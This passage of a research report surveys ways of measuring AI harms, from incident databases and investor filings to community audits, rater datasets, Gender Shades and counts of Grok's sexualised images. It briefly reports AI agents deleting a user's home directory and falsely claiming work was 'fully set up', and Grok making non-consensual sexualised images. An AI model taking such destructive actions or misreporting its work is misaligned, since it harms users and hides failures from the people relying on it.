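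Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading a count of recorded incidents can be. They looked for conversations in which an American user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Using surveys, web traffic and figures published by OpenAI, they estimated that the real number of such conversations was about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They also estimated that the total number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third.

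The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation to account for the uncertainty, which gave a weight of only 59% to the conclusion that chatbots had become safer per conversation. But no plausible correction would reduce millions of conversations to a dozen. News reports and lawsuits described what had happened to particular people, often teenagers, while the developer provided the only direct figures for how often users raise the subject and how often the chatbot responds badly.

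### What companies tell investors

Model cards are voluntary, so a developer can leave out whatever it likes. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, however, must disclose "material" risks in their filings, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to compare disclosures with incidents more directly. For 1,901 incidents involving registered companies, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. They sorted both incidents and filings by the 24 narrower domains of the MIT repository, which had by then grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

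Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose either before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of "social system harms", which include damage to public information, democratic processes and the distribution of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet mentioned no risk of that type in its filings before or after.

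The gap also appears within companies, which suggests that it isn't only because the companies behind social harms are more secretive. Alphabet had already disclosed the risk type for 66% of its system failures but for none of its social system harms, and Microsoft's figures were 60% and none. Disclosure has improved overall. The share of incidents whose type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it was still 96% for the period since the start of 2024.

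These results fit the prediction that companies report harms that could cost them money more fully than harms to other people. The results do not show that companies fail to understand harms to other people. A filing exists to inform investors, so a company can omit a harm that costs it nothing and still comply with the law. Allmendinger and colleagues could see only what companies disclosed, so they could not tell whether an omitted harm cost the company little or whether it cost a lot and the company did not disclose it.

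The results also bear on the argument about divided responsibility, because deployers warned investors less often than suppliers did, even though deployers are usually closer to the people affected. Companies had already disclosed the risk type in 58% of incidents where they supplied the AI system, compared with 24% where they deployed someone else's. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. The difference may also reflect which companies are deployers, since a few large firms dominate the sample.

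The test favours companies by counting a general sentence about a type of risk as disclosure, even if it describes nothing like the actual incident. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database and two similar collections, so the study has the same bias towards large companies and English-language news. The test also omits private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

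### What people post about

None of these records contains much direct testimony from the people who use AI systems or live with their effects. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for it on Reddit, a discussion site. Most of the researchers work at Google, so a developer's own staff were looking outside the company for evidence of harm.

The researchers began with 5.7 million posts from 1,000 forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 that seemed to concern harm from AI, including fears that caused the writer real distress. Without being given an existing list of harms, it then summarised each post, extracted the main complaints and merged similar ones into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The researchers checked samples by hand at each stage and found that about three in ten of the selected posts were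 not really about AI harm, so the dataset is better for discovering kinds of complaint than for counting them.

Nearly half of the posts expressed general frustration, often about glitches or subscriptions. The rest covered much of what experts had already listed. When the researchers compared their categories with the MIT repository's 24 narrower domains, they judged 13 fully covered, eight partly covered and three absent. The absent domains included the concentration of power, a harm that companies also almost never disclose to investors.

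Reddit users also described problems that the repository's categories do not single out. Delivery drivers and other gig workers complained that algorithms set their pay unpredictably. Office workers described managers who ordered them to use AI and left them to correct its output. Some people could not find out how to stop a company from training models on their data, or discovered that an update had reset their choice. In about 8,500 posts, users expressed grief at losing an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it withdrew GPT-4o for good. The reaction was visible on Reddit within days, though an editor of an incident database might not count the withdrawal of a product as an incident.

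Other posts concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. One person found that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another was repeatedly assured that a system was "fully set up", then tested it and found that the agent had never built the part that did the work. Rowe and colleagues point out that an agent's confident reports can hide its failures from the user. A developer who relied on complaints would hear about those failures only after the user found them, if they ever did.

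Like complaints about content moderation, these posts are better evidence of a harm than of its cause, because a driver who calls a pay algorithm manipulative can usually see only their own earnings. Rowe and colleagues accept this and treat the posts as an early warning that researchers can use to decide where to look.

The method also captures some people's complaints much better than others'. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers did not test how well the language model handled other languages. They chose the forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm, which favours people who already talk about AI. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer, so harms to people who do not post are mostly missing. The filter also rejected any post that did not explicitly mention an AI tool, so it would have missed complaints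 from people who did not know that software was involved, such as the patients whom Optum's software passed over.

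## Experiments on what affected people notice that specialists miss

Reddit posts record what users noticed, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a specialist testing the same system would have noticed it too. To learn whether disabled people find chatbot faults that safety specialists miss, researchers could give equal numbers of each the same chatbot, tools and amount of time, and keep the two groups apart. They would also need a third group of people who are neither disabled nor specialists. Without it, a fault that disabled people reported and specialists missed might be one that any non-specialist would notice. Someone who didn't know which group had reported a fault would then check whether it was real.

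That check is easy for some faults, such as an image with text in the wrong language, and hard for others, such as a condescending reply, which can't be looked up. In a controlled experiment, the researcher also fixes the task in advance, so participants have no chance to say that it is the wrong task.

Existing studies have only some parts of this design, and people often confuse three kinds of results. Two groups may find different problems. They may disagree about how bad the same output is, which doesn't mean that either noticed something the other missed. Or one group may be more accurate, meaning that more of its reports turn out to be true.

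### Community workshops

In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues at Google asked 36 people with knowledge of Pakistan, India or Bangladesh what image generators got wrong about those cultures. The researchers turned participants' suggestions of things to draw into 120 prompts and ran each prompt on two of four models, including DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Each participant then discussed the images from four or five prompts in a focus group.

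Some of the faults were plain errors. Images for Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi text, and a prompt for Heer Ranjha, a Punjabi love story about a rural couple, produced a lone man who looked like a king. Other complaints were matters of judgement. A prompt about people spending the day in Peshawar produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws, but one participant had wanted to see the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork.

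Participants noticed different problems depending on their country and caste. Bangladeshi and Pakistani participants in particular objected that the models treated India as the whole of South Asia. A Dalit academic from India, whose community is at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, pointed out that a picture of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali showed an upper-caste celebration. A panel of upper-caste Indians could well have missed both problems.

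No other group examined the images, so the study can't show that a safety specialist would have missed the Hindi text. Of the 36 participants, 26 were academics or worked in fields such as museums and the arts, so most were specialists in culture rather than ordinary users. Qadri and colleagues also did not vary the wording of prompts systematically, which limited what they could infer about why the models produced these images.

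Research on disability has a similar gap. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites focus groups, reported by Gadiraju and colleagues in 2023, in which disabled participants found language models' output subtly offensive and reductive. The same review cites tests in which language models associated disability with negative sentiment, and one in which a GPT model screening résumés penalised disability-related credentials. The focus groups seem to have caught problems of tone, while the tests caught differences in treatment. But these were separate studies, so the contrast may come from the questions the researchers asked rather than from who answered them.

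*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. As an example of misrepresentation, the paper gives a ChatGPT answer about Captain Cook that mentioned rising tensions and his death but left out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought. The educators discussed misrepresentations they had met and designed tools for catching them. One request was for a way to trace a source's genealogy, meaning whom the knowledge came from, which matters a great deal in Hawaiian practice. The workshops are good evidence of what the educators wanted to check, but they did not measure how many errors the educators would catch.

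Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that their queer community workshop had no comparison audit either. Its participants also had backgrounds in AI, and the organisers matched them to topics by expertise. If the groups found something unusual, it would be hard to tell whether this was because of their lived experience or their technical training.

### Lay auditors and experts

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) had 17 people without technical training audit Perspective API, widely used software that scores how toxic a comment is. They used IndieLabel, a tool that lets such people audit a content moderation system. Experts had already audited Perspective, which allows a closer comparison between their findings and the participants'.

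Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains how IndieLabel works. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The tool uses these ratings to predict how the same person would rate a much larger set, and it displays the comments for which Perspective's rating differs from the prediction. The user picks a topic, looks through these comments and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

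The participants found the same kinds of problem as the earlier expert audits, and some that had received little attention. For example, Perspective failed to flag veiled hate, and it flagged slurs that the groups they once targeted have reclaimed. This is fairly good evidence that lay people can find different problems from experts, and it fits what Dennler and colleagues' workshop teams said about disguised hate speech.

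The study is weaker evidence that experts can't find these problems. The experts had worked earlier, without IndieLabel, and may have noticed problems that they never published. With the same tool and half hour, they might have found the reclaimed slurs too. The study also doesn't show that the lay auditors were more accurate, because IndieLabel counts a disagreement with the user as a possible error by the software. Users also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others didn't want it used in their community at all.

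*Learning AI Auditing* (Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to checking accuracy. In a two-week workshop, 14 teenagers, aged 14 and 15, audited the image model behind Effect House, TikTok's tool for making video filters. They chose to examine how the model represented people in different occupations, and counted changes in race, gender and age. The researchers, who had auditing experience, then made their own count. The two counts differed slightly but led to similar conclusions.

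The teenagers themselves also raised age bias, which professional audits seldom examine. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) also found that young people drew on their identities and experiences to decide what to test. But Morales-Navarro and colleagues designed the exercise and supported the teenagers through it, and they checked the results without having a separate team of experts look for problems. The study therefore suggests that teenagers with good support can audit competently, but not that they do it better than professionals.

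### Different ratings of the same output

In the largest studies, researchers show everyone the same output and ask how harmful it is. These studies can measure disagreement precisely, but they can't show who would have found the problem unprompted, because the researchers have already shown it to everyone.

In *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 2,179 Americans image search results that earlier work had identified as biased. The table gives the share of each group who rated the results at least somewhat harmful.

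| Search results | Marginalised gender / others | Marginalised sexual orientation / others | Marginalised race / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors or doctors, all men | 69.1% / 45.2% | 67.1% / 56.5% | 54.9% / 61.6% |
| Weddings or couples, all heterosexual | 41.6% / 23.5% | 47.2% / 27.7% | 27.6% / 35.2% |
| Babies or chief executives, all white | 74.5% / 56.0% | 75.9% / 61.6% | 62.9% / 66.2% |

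After allowing for other factors, people of marginalised genders had 1.56 to 1.89 times the odds of giving a more severe rating, and people of marginalised sexual orientations had 1.25 to 1.84 times the odds. The ratings had no such pattern by race, even for the all-white results. People of marginalised races rated the weddings and couples slightly less severely than white people did.

Kingsley and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that wide discussion of racism may have made everyone more alert to racial bias. Some participants treated racial variety as enough and disregarded everything else. One noticed that most of the couples in a set of wedding images were straight, but still called the set harmless because it showed several races.

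Group membership therefore does not fully predict who will object. People who often experienced discrimination also gave more severe ratings, as did those with friends or relatives of marginalised genders or sexual orientations. Feeling familiar with algorithms made no detectable difference.

### Specialists against a crowd

Two datasets compare the ratings of specialists with those of a varied crowd, and they point in opposite directions.

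For the DICES dataset, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 350 conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 Americans and dropped 19 for poor-quality work, leaving 104 who had each rated every conversation. An in-house safety specialist also rated each one, and a pool of five specialists verified the rating. The specialists and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, only the specialists considered the chatbot unsafe, and in the other 4%, only the crowd did.

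A majority vote can hide the views of the people in question, so the specialists may have missed more than the very small amount this comparison suggests. If all 23 Black raters had called a conversation unsafe and everyone else had called it safe, the crowd's label would have been "safe". The specialists also write the guidelines for raters, so part of the 30% may reflect their knowledge of company policy rather than a better ability to recognize harm.

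Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, found the reverse with images. Their DIVE dataset contains 1,000 images, each with the prompt that produced it, and ratings from 637 people recruited in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. A panel of five raters trained in safety policy had judged safe many of the images that these people considered harmful, especially images involving bias.

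The way the researchers chose the images exaggerates this result. Every image came from a contest whose entrants had submitted it as unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues wanted contested images, so they gave priority to those on which six verdicts, the entrant's and five trained raters', split evenly. Because the entrant's verdict was always "unsafe", three of the five raters had judged these images safe. Next came images that four of the five had judged safe. The dataset was therefore bound to contain many images that the trained raters had missed, if those images were in fact harmful. The higher rate for bias may be more informative, since the same rule applied to every type of harm, but images involving bias may simply have split the vote more often.

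Differences between demographic groups in DIVE were real but small on average. When raters judged how harmful they personally found an image, a randomly chosen Black rater had a 57% chance of finding it more harmful than a randomly chosen white rater did, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, the figures fell to 53% for Black and white raters and 52% for women and men.

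Small average differences between groups can still change the verdict on particular images. Companies usually ask only three to five people to rate each image, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five. Of the 450 bias images, panels of South Asian, Latino or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5–6%) that panels drawn from everyone else would probably have passed. A company that recruited raters without regard to background could easily miss those images when it averaged the ratings.

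Rastogi and colleagues tried a cheaper method, in which a small model from Google's Gemma family imitated raters from each group. Telling the model which group to represent raised the correlation between its scores and that group's from about 0.02 to 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is much too low for the model to replace people, though larger models may do better.

### Who is right

Neither dataset can show which group was more accurate, because each comparison has to treat one group's opinion as the standard. Rastogi and colleagues call it a "false negative" when trained raters pass an image that the varied crowd considered harmful, but if the trained raters were the standard, the same image would be a false alarm by the crowd. The study also didn't record the trained raters' backgrounds, so it can't separate the effect of their training from that of their own experience.

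How much affected people's reactions count as evidence depends on the harm. If an image may be insulting to Black people, their reactions are a large part of the evidence, and a specialist who feels no insult hasn't refuted them. But nobody's reaction can settle whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous. The standard safety rating puts both kinds of question on one form and averages the answers, which is a poor way to answer either kind.

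These experiments therefore give little support to the strong claim that affected people understand a harm best, because they did not test people's explanations of a system's behaviour against company data. They give more support to the weak claim, particularly for cultural errors and coded language, where people had specific knowledge that others could check.

The systems in these experiments are now old. Qadri and colleagues tested image generators from 2023 or earlier, IndieLabel's participants audited a toxicity scorer in 2022, and the searches in Kingsley and colleagues' experiment come from reports published between 2015 and 2022. DIVE showed that raters disagree about images as well as chatbots, and participants in the Hawai'i workshops had complaints about newer chatbots much like those South Asian participants had made about image generators, but neither study repeated the earlier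 test on a newer model. Findings about particular faults probably go out of date faster than findings about people. For example, a newer image generator might write Bengali correctly, but a Bangladeshi user would still be more likely than most testers to notice if it didn't.

### The make-up of red teams

Developers often look for harms with a red team, a group that attacks a system to expose its faults. If affected people notice different things, changing who is on the team should change what it finds. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls diverse participation essential because faults often affect demographic groups differently. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming in practice, lists gender, age and personal relationships among the factors that affect who takes part, what they do and how they see the work. Both papers make it plausible that membership matters,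 but neither measures how many faults one team finds that another misses.

Measuring what affected people notice that specialists miss would be difficult, because a team's methods also affect what it finds. In a case study of automated red teaming, *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) found that how discriminatory a model appeared depended heavily on which technique, or which attacking model, the testers chose. Suppose a team of disabled testers and a team of security engineers each attacked a chatbot using their own methods and found different faults. The difference could come from who they were or from how they worked. To tell which, researchers would have to have both teams use each method.

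## Tests of commercial systems from the outside

Investigators with only black-box access can test many commercial AI products without the company's help, as Global Witness did when it bought job advertisements on Facebook. A test usually goes like this:

1. Choose what to compare. This may be groups of people whom the product might treat differently, or kinds of request that might produce a harmful reply.
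2. Build a test set with enough examples of each. The examples should be alike in other respects, so that a difference in results points to the group and not to, say, worse photographs.
3. Send every example to the product and save the output with the date, because the company can change the product at any time.
4. Label each output as right or wrong, harmful or harmless. The person or software that does this will make some mistakes.
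5. Calculate the error rate for each group separately and compare the rates.
6. Estimate how far chance could have moved each rate. If the product got a share *p* of *n* examples wrong, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). An error rate of 20% has a margin of about 8 percentage points with 100 examples and 2.5 points with 1,000.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in which examples the auditor picked. It does not account for wrong labels, or for differences between the test set and the inputs the product receives in ordinary use.

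### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) set the pattern for these tests. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, so the test of Microsoft's product was not fully external, but the pair tested the services the companies sold to customers.

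The companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on the standard collections of test photographs, which would have been little help in measuring error rates for darker-skinned women anyway. In IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. That is about 22 people, so an error rate of a third would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

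Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and most people in the African countries have much darker skin than most people in the Nordic ones. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the last three "darker". Because the products classified people only as women or men, the researchers used the same two labels, which they assigned by name, title and appearance. The table gives the share of each group that each product misclassified.

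| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these rates as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would normally mean the share of a product's "female" answers that were wrong. Its numbers add up only if they are the share of each group misclassified.)

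A customer who saw only the overall accuracy would see 93.7% for Microsoft's product and 87.9% for IBM's. Each figure is an average of the four groups, weighted by their number of faces, so it depends on who is in the test set. If the parliamentarians had had the same mix as IJB-A, where 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men, IBM's overall error rate would have fallen from 12.1% to about 5%, even though the product would still have misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

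Splitting the results by one characteristic can mislead too. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, which looks like a general problem with dark skin, but it made hardly any mistakes with darker-skinned men.

Chance can't explain gaps this large. IBM's product misclassified 34.7% of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the set, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, and its error rate for lighter-skinned men was 34 points lower. Photograph quality was a more serious worry, because the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at the South African portraits alone, which were of good quality and included people of both skin groups. In that subset, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Its lack of errors on lighter-skinned women is weaker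 evidence than it seems, since there were only about 27 of them and a product with a true error rate of 10% could classify them all correctly by luck. But the rate for darker-skinned women is based on about 154 people, and the other two products did even worse with them.

This doesn't prove that the products failed because of skin colour itself. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training photographs. The companies' documentation did not describe those photographs, so only the companies could check. IBM also had evidence of a problem, because its software gave each answer a confidence score and the scores were lowest for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru made their test set public, so the products could be re-tested after the companies updated them.

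### Grok's public images

*Gender Shades* measured how three products performed on a chosen set of faces. Measuring how many people the products misclassified in daily use would have required a sample of the photographs customers submitted, which companies seldom show to outsiders. In the winter of 2025–26, outsiders got something close to such a sample from another company because its chatbot posted its output publicly.

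The chatbot was Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. Grok has an account on X, so anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph, ask Grok to alter it, and see the result posted under the original. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests to undress people, mostly women, multiplied. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for *The New York Times* by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

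The people whose photographs Grok sexualised could tell that something was wrong without help from researchers. On 5 January, one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a sexualised picture of herself. But she had no way of knowing how many other people Grok had been used to make such pictures of.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, published the first large sample the same day. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users, all from 25 December to 1 January. Many of the posts were ordinary questions, but at least a quarter of all the posts asked for an image. Google's Gemini model labelled each image by whether it showed a person, how old and of what gender the person seemed, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. It labelled 53% of the images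 as showing minimal attire, and 81% of those showed women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions, though a check that small could miss an error of up to about 10 percentage points.

Gemini classified about 400 of the images (2%) as showing someone aged 18 or under. Bouchaud looked through these and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Many of the others came from teenagers who had posted a picture of themselves with an innocent request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then asked Grok to sexualise the picture, and it did.

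### Working through the estimate of three million

The most widely repeated figure came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its earlier research on X. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It used an AI classifier to help identify sexualised images, which it defined as those showing a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

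The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the results. CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images (65%) as sexualised. Grok had posted about 4.62 million images in all, and 65% of that is 3.0 million.

The sampling error on this estimate is small. The standard error of the 65% is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.34 percentage points, which is roughly 15,600 of the 4.62 million images. Doubling it gives a 95% margin of about 30,000 images. If the classifier had made no mistakes, the true number would almost certainly lie between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

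But classifiers make mistakes, and even a modest error rate affects the estimate more than chance variation in the sample. If CCDH's classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the images that weren't sexualised, the true total would be about 85,000 lower than the estimate. If it missed 5% of those that were, the total would be about 160,000 higher. If it did both, the errors would partly cancel out, and the total would be about 77,000 higher. These rates are hypothetical, not measured. Hand-checking a few thousand labels would reduce such errors, but a larger sample would not. Even with errors of this size, the total would still be in the millions.

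The figure for children is much less secure. CCDH identified 101 sexualised images in the sample that appeared to show children, and from these it estimated a total of 23,338. Each sampled image represents about 231 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in classifying the images could widen that range a good deal. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the remaining images would produce about 20 false cases, a fifth of the 101 identified. It is also often hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

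Bouchaud's 30 images in a sample of the same size would imply a rate less than a third as high. The two counts used different definitions, and Bouchaud's stopped on 1 January, just as the surge began, so they don't contradict each other. Still, the difference is a reason to treat 23,000 as an order of magnitude. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but the figure is a middle estimate rather than a minimum, and the category it covers includes swimwear and is not a legal one.

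### Why another count found 1.8 million

Conger and colleagues used a different method and got a lower total. They took 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, used one AI model to find those containing women and another to find those that were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised pictures of women. At that rate, 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days would be sexualised pictures of women.

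Most of the difference comes from what each group counted. CCDH included men and children. It also covered two more days, but these added only about 200,000 images of any kind. Leaving out men matters more. If women made up 81% of CCDH's sexualised images, as they did of AI Forensics' images of people in minimal attire, then about 53% of all the images would be sexualised pictures of women, or 2.3 million over the nine days. The remaining gap of about half a million probably comes from the newspaper's narrower definition or more cautious classifier. Conger and colleagues call their own estimate conservative. AI Forensics' figures imply that 43% of its images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's 41%, although the two samples barely overlap in time.

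Neither total measures how many images were made without consent, which is the harm people complained of. A classifier can recognise a bikini but cannot detect whether the person pictured agreed to the image. Musk's picture of himself would count as sexualised under CCDH's definition. The requests are better evidence than the images. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies calling on Grok were to another person's post, though this includes replies from people who only wanted a question answered. The Guardian reported that a doctoral student at Trinity College Dublin read roughly 500 posts in which users prompted Grok, and nearly three-quarters asked for non-consensual images of real women or children with clothing removed or added. Most of the sexualised images were probably non-consensual, but nobody outside the company has measured the share.

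Investigators who write their own prompts can state whether the people pictured have consented. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters told Grok that the people in the photographs had not consented, and Grok still made sexualised images of them. The test does not show how often users got the same result.

### X's restrictions and the images nobody could sample

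X and xAI did not answer Conger and colleagues' questions. On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images dropped sharply. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok a few days later. On 14 January X said nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. After that Grok ignored most requests for bikinis, but it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

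AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated the first measurement on images from 13 and 14 January and found that the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. The group reasonably takes this as a sign of new safeguards, but the sample can't show how much of the drop came from them rather than from the paywall or users moving elsewhere. Many of the old images also stayed up. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

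The restrictions applied to Grok's account on X. AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website, where people make images in private, would still produce far more explicit pictures, including full nudity and sexual acts. Outsiders can use such tests to show that private abuse is possible, but they can't measure how much of it occurs. Only xAI has the records, and it could use them to count every image, public or private, without sampling.

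Outside tests work especially badly for sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material online, found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. An ordinary auditor could not legally have looked for such images by sending Grok prompts and saving the replies, because British law forbids possessing them even when software made them, as Ofcom (2026) points out. The foundation's finding does not show how many the app made.

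### What regulators have asked since

A sample of images is also weak evidence of why Grok made them. The same 20,000 pictures could come from a product with no filter, one whose filter failed, or one whose makers chose to allow them. Vergnolle argues that xAI removed its safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Her evidence comes from lawsuits against the company and from inside it, including internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

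Regulators can demand evidence from a company as well as test its systems from the outside. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and sent it legally binding requests for information the following week. Staff also used Ofcom's own accounts to observe X, and Grok on X, in February and March, according to its *Transparency notice* (2026).

Ofcom's powers do not cover the private images, however. The law covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with each other, searches the internet or can generate pornography, and in the last case the law mainly requires age checks. Ofcom therefore concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. In February the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened a separate case into both X and xAI, which covers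 the development of Grok as well as its use.

By October, Ofcom had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the case to illegal content, on which Ofcom had not yet reached a provisional decision. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

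The European Union's case centres on what X knew before it released the feature. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission asks whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a report on them beforehand, as the law requires for changes with a critical effect on risk. The case was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". X's staff may have known more than they wrote down.

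Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems designed to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban extends to general-purpose systems like Grok if such images are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks effective safeguards. An outsider with black-box access can often show that an output is reproducible by repeating the request. It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were reasonable without knowing what the company built and tried.

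## Journalists' investigations using records, code and data

Anyone could send Grok a request and look at the reply, but people outside a court or welfare office can't do that with the software that scores defendants or benefit claimants. To examine that software, journalists need either records of its past scores or the software itself. They often get these from governments, because public records laws can cover a system that a public agency uses even if a private company built it.

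### From a records request to a published test

Birhane and colleagues looked at audits by two American newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, and found that they usually begin with tips from the public, after a system is already in use. Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, began its work on welfare algorithms with a sales claim instead. Accenture, the consultancy that helped the Dutch city of Rotterdam build software to predict welfare fraud, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes". A city alderman had also told a broadcaster that there was no bias in the algorithm's inputs or outputs. According to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the reporters tested those claims roughly as follows:

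1. They asked the press office whether the agency used machine learning and what data went into it. The answers also gave them an idea of how cooperative the agency would be.
2. They requested documents under public records law. Privacy assessments and caseworkers' manuals are fairly easy to get. Source code is hard to get, and so is the model file, which calculates the scores. Training data is the hardest. With a reluctant agency they asked for documents first, because a request for code could end the conversation.
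3. They ran tests on the model. Where an agency withholds the model file, reporters can try to build a similar model, and Rotterdam at one point agreed to create artificial training data for that purpose.
4. They looked for people the system had flagged, through lawyers, community centres, Facebook groups and informal mothers' groups. Those people could use European data protection law to request their own score and the data behind it.
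5. They asked outside specialists to review the method before and after the tests, gave the city three weeks to respond, and published their materials so that others could check the work.

The interviews helped the reporters test Rotterdam's model as well as write the story. The model had 315 inputs, far too many to try in every combination, and the interviews suggested which combinations to try. The test results then showed them whom to look for next.

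Lighthouse Reports names ten specialists who reviewed the experiment, including the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. She had earlier proved an important result about the investigation that set the pattern for this kind of reporting.

### ProPublica and COMPAS

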